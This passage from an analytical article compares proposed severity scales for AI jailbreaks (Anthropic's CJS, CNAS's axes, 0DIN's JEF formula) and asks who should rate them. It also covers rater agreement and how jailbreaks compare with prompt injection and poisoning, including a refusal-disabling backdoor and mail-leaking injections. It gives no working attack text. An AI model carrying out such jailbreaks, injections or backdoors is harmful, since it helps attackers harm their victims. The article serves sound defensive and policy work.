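Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The company is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it scores them on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
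|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 (Informational). Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the sum into a provisional level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

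Raters can use judgment to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known flaws. A narrow and unreliable technique could therefore get a high rating if it revealed one critical flaw in widely used software.

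Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability mostly describe how likely an attack is. CJS is therefore closer to a measure of risk than of severity. If someone posts a secret jailbreak online, its score can rise even though its output stays the same. The draft also adds ordinal scores, as CVSS 3.1 does, so an extra point for discoverability offsets a lost point for capability gain. Anthropic offers no evidence that the two points are equivalent.

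### How Log4Shell falls to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model finds this flaw at two different times:

| Step | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find the flaw? | No, by assumption | Yes, every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
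| The other three axes | The rater adds them to the score | The rater ignores them |
| CJS level | Depends on the sum, and judgment can raise it | CJS-0 |

The model's output is the same in both cases, but CJS measures how much the jailbreak adds to what is already available. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix, since blocking an answer that every scanner gives would protect nobody. A CVSS base score measures the flaw itself, regardless of who else can find it, so Log4Shell's is still 10.0.

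It also means a CJS level can go out of date as other tools improve. A list that mixes jailbreaks scored in different months would compare them against different sets of tools, so each score needs a date and someone has to keep rescoring.

Raters could also disagree about which tools to count in Anthropic's baseline, which includes publicly available scanners and other models. Suppose a new jailbreak lets a model find a certain kind of flaw, and a rival model can find the same kind only after a cheap jailbreak of its own. This is realistic, since FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that some leading models are cheap to jailbreak. A rater who counts the jailbroken rival as an available tool would rate the new jailbreak CJS-0, while one who counts only what the rival does with its safeguards working might rate it much higher.

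A small disagreement about capability gain can greatly change a jailbreak's rating. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective for many kinds of attack, so it gets top scores on the other three axes. It is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is scored as zero, but if capability gain gets even the lowest score above zero, the points from the other axes count too.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's jailbreak gave no capability gain and would get CJS-0. Someone who shared the government's view could try to raise that level by citing Moussouris's argument that nobody could remove the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She means this as a reason not to treat it as a jailbreak, but Anthropic's draft lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise the level. Anthropic could answer that its new classifier was a quick fix. The draft also leaves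 it unclear whether judgment can raise the level of a jailbreak once scoring has stopped at zero. A shared scale would have given the two sides more specific questions to argue about in June, but they might still have reached different answers.

### Other ways to score a jailbreak

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, before the government had lifted the controls. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and judge it on four axes:

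- Universality: does it work for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields?
- Depth: does it work for a single answer, for a conversation or for an agent doing a long task?
- Unlocks: how dangerous is the content, and could people already get it elsewhere?
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak?

CJS has no axis for depth, which could matter for Fable 5. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. An agent can carry out many steps of an attack by itself, so the extension could make the jailbreak considerably more dangerous. CJS raters might differ on whether to count some of that added danger under ease of weaponization.

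0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models. R is the share of test subjects for which it works, or 0 if nobody can adapt it to a different subject. F is the average quality of the forbidden output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 0.8. The four terms add 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a score of 6.95.

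JEF's five standard tests cover two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the text of a Harry Potter book. The formula gives each subject the same weight and has no term for the harm an output could do, although 0DIN presents JEF as a ranking by efficacy and risk. A jailbreak that produces only the novel can therefore score as high as one that produces only anthrax instructions, if both work on the same models and the outputs are equally complete.

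The most recent proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a "CVSS-style rating system". It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

### Where the order reverses

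Other companies' models can affect a jailbreak's CJS level and JEF score in opposite ways. The CJS level falls if those models can produce the same output, because the capability gain is smaller, but the JEF score rises if the jailbreak also works on them.

The Amazon case shows how large the difference could be. Anthropic named eight other models, from three companies including itself, that could produce the same exploit demonstration. Suppose each had needed the same jailbreak to do so. 0DIN caps the counts at five vendors and 31 models, so moving from one vendor and one model to three vendors and nine models would add

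10 × (0.25 × 2/5 + 0.15 × 8/31) = 1.4 points

to the JEF score. The same fact would reduce the CJS level to zero if the rater counts jailbroken models as available tools.

Two hypothetical jailbreaks can therefore rank in one order on one scale and in the reverse order on another. Suppose 0DIN replaced its standard tests with five kinds of cyberattack. The first jailbreak is a published prompt that works on all 31 models and for four of the five kinds, with an output quality of 80%, but it explains only attacks that free tools already carry out. The second is a secret technique that works on one model and for one kind, with a quality of 95%, and it lets an agent find critical, unknown flaws in widely used software.

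| System | Published prompt | Secret technique |
|---|---|---|
| CJS | CJS-0, because the capability gain is zero | Higher, because the rater can raise the level for a novel critical flaw |
| JEF | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| CNAS axes | High universality and diffusion, low depth and unlocks | High depth and unlocks, low universality and diffusion |

CJS ranks the secret technique first, while JEF ranks the published prompt first. CNAS gives no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still rank the attacks differently.

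The CJS order is the more convincing ranking of how much damage each jailbreak could do, because the published prompt gives attackers nothing new. JEF's order is more useful for finding a weakness that many developers share. A company that pays for jailbreaks might reasonably want that information, but it should not treat the JEF score as a measure of harm.

### Who should give the score?

Developers have an obvious incentive to underrate jailbreaks of their own models. They like to advertise that their models withstand attacks, and a severe rating can lead to expensive fixes or a government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers grade submissions themselves, often with unpublished criteria, and that a jailbreak given one developer's top rating might barely concern another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says these developers listen to findings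 but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

Nobody can lower the floor, so a developer cannot calculate CJS-3 and then argue the rating down to CJS-1. But the developer can still choose low scores for the axes, especially for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. The floor therefore offers little protection against bias if the developer sets those scores itself.

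The other parties in June also had interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells cloud services to the government. Nolan reports that the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. CNAS would have government agencies do the scoring, but one of them, CAISI, is part of the department that imposed the controls. Kessler also confirmed that other departments did not review the order. Such a review might have exposed disagreements before the government acted.

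Industry groups cannot fully solve the problem either. Frontier Model Forum members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their rivalry might stop them from excusing each other's failures, but they share an interest in a scale that rarely produces severe ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale run by the companies it rates will lack credibility. Its author, a founding member of the AIVSS project, would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, perhaps as part of AIVSS. But AIVSS also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

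Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would show how often this happened. Later, an independent clearing house could receive all reports and grade them on one scale. These measures would make biased ratings easier to notice. The clearing house would still need funding, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers pay for its bounties.

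Anthropic accepts that "any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect", but replies mainly that developers and governments still need a common way to describe roughly how serious a finding is. It has invited criticism of the draft and promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models. It has also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise that programme because researchers can join without a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies what they found. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

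According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google thinks special reporting programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several fields. The two respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Even if Google is right about repairs, users and governments would still need to know how serious an unrepaired jailbreak is.

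### Would independent raters agree?

Anthropic's draft, CNAS's proposal and 0DIN's description of JEF all lack a test in which several people score the same jailbreaks. The systems probably differ a lot in reliability. JEF should be the most consistent, because programs check most of the output and a formula does the rest of the scoring. Two people who run the same tests on the same models should get nearly the same score.

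They could still get different scores by choosing different tests. If 0DIN's example jailbreak were tested on two more subjects and failed on both, it would work for two of five instead of two of three, and its score would fall from 6.95 to 6.15. Even if JEF scores were perfectly consistent, they could still rank jailbreaks badly, because JEF leaves out harm.

CJS depends more on judgment, although capability gain is easier to check than most aspects of severity. Raters can give the same task to other models, as Anthropic did, and count how often each succeeds. They would first need to agree on which models to use, how many attempts to allow and how much help to give.

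The rule for raising levels could reduce this agreement. If two raters always calculated the same provisional level, but each independently raised it in 30% of cases, they would disagree about whether to raise it in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases. These disagreements would also be large, because each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

A good test would use a set of old jailbreak reports, with developer and model names removed where possible. Raters from AI companies, government and universities would score them from the same evidence. Differences within each group would show how unreliable the scale is, and a consistent gap between groups would suggest bias. Hiding the developer's name from only half the raters would show whether company employees are more lenient towards their employer's models.

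### Ranking jailbreaks against injection and poisoning

A reliable CJS score would still not show whether a jailbreak is worse than a prompt injection, because the victims are different. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually wants its help to harm other people, so it makes sense to ask how much the model adds to the attacker's abilities. In an indirect injection, the attacker turns a system against its user, and the important question is what the user loses.

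CJS and CVSS can each give their lowest rating to an attack that the other would rate as serious. In the earlier mail leak example, a rater might decide that phishing emails already let attackers steal mailboxes, so the capability gain is zero and the attack gets CJS-0, even though the owner has lost every message. CVSS can give a score of 0 to a jailbreak that produces weapon-making instructions.

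Some kinds of poisoning fit CJS better than others. A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals can be used much like a jailbreak, so a rater can ask what new abilities it gives an attacker. If poisoned data makes a coding assistant write insecure programs, the harm falls on the people who use those programs. The attacker may also gain a way into their computers, but CJS has no axis for the number of computers or their contents.

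Resilient Cyber points out that the severity of a jailbreak also depends on the setting. The same technique could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a disaster in an agent that controls a company's live systems. CJS scores don't account for what a particular system can reach. Companies could adjust the score for their own systems, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

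In Anthropic's defence, it designed CJS to sort cyber jailbreaks and not to compare attack classes. A scale for all the classes would need a measure that applies to every victim. One candidate is the extra harm that an attack causes:

extra harm = expected harm with the attack − expected harm without it

Ranking attacks by the extra harm they cause keeps the idea behind capability gain but counts losses to anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection leaks a firm's mail and costs it $1 million, and that the attacker would otherwise have had a 30% chance of stealing the same mail by phishing. The injection's extra harm is $700,000. Suppose also that 200 criminals use a jailbreak, and each attempts one attack that would cost its victim $1 million. If the jailbreak raises their chance of success from 2% to 2.5%, its extra harm is 200 × 0.005 × $1 million = $1 million, and it ranks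 above the injection. If it raises their chance only to 2.2%, its extra harm is $400,000, and it ranks below the injection.

The two attacks tie when the chance of success rises to 2.35%. A change that small would be hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 27,000 attempted attacks with the jailbreak and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.
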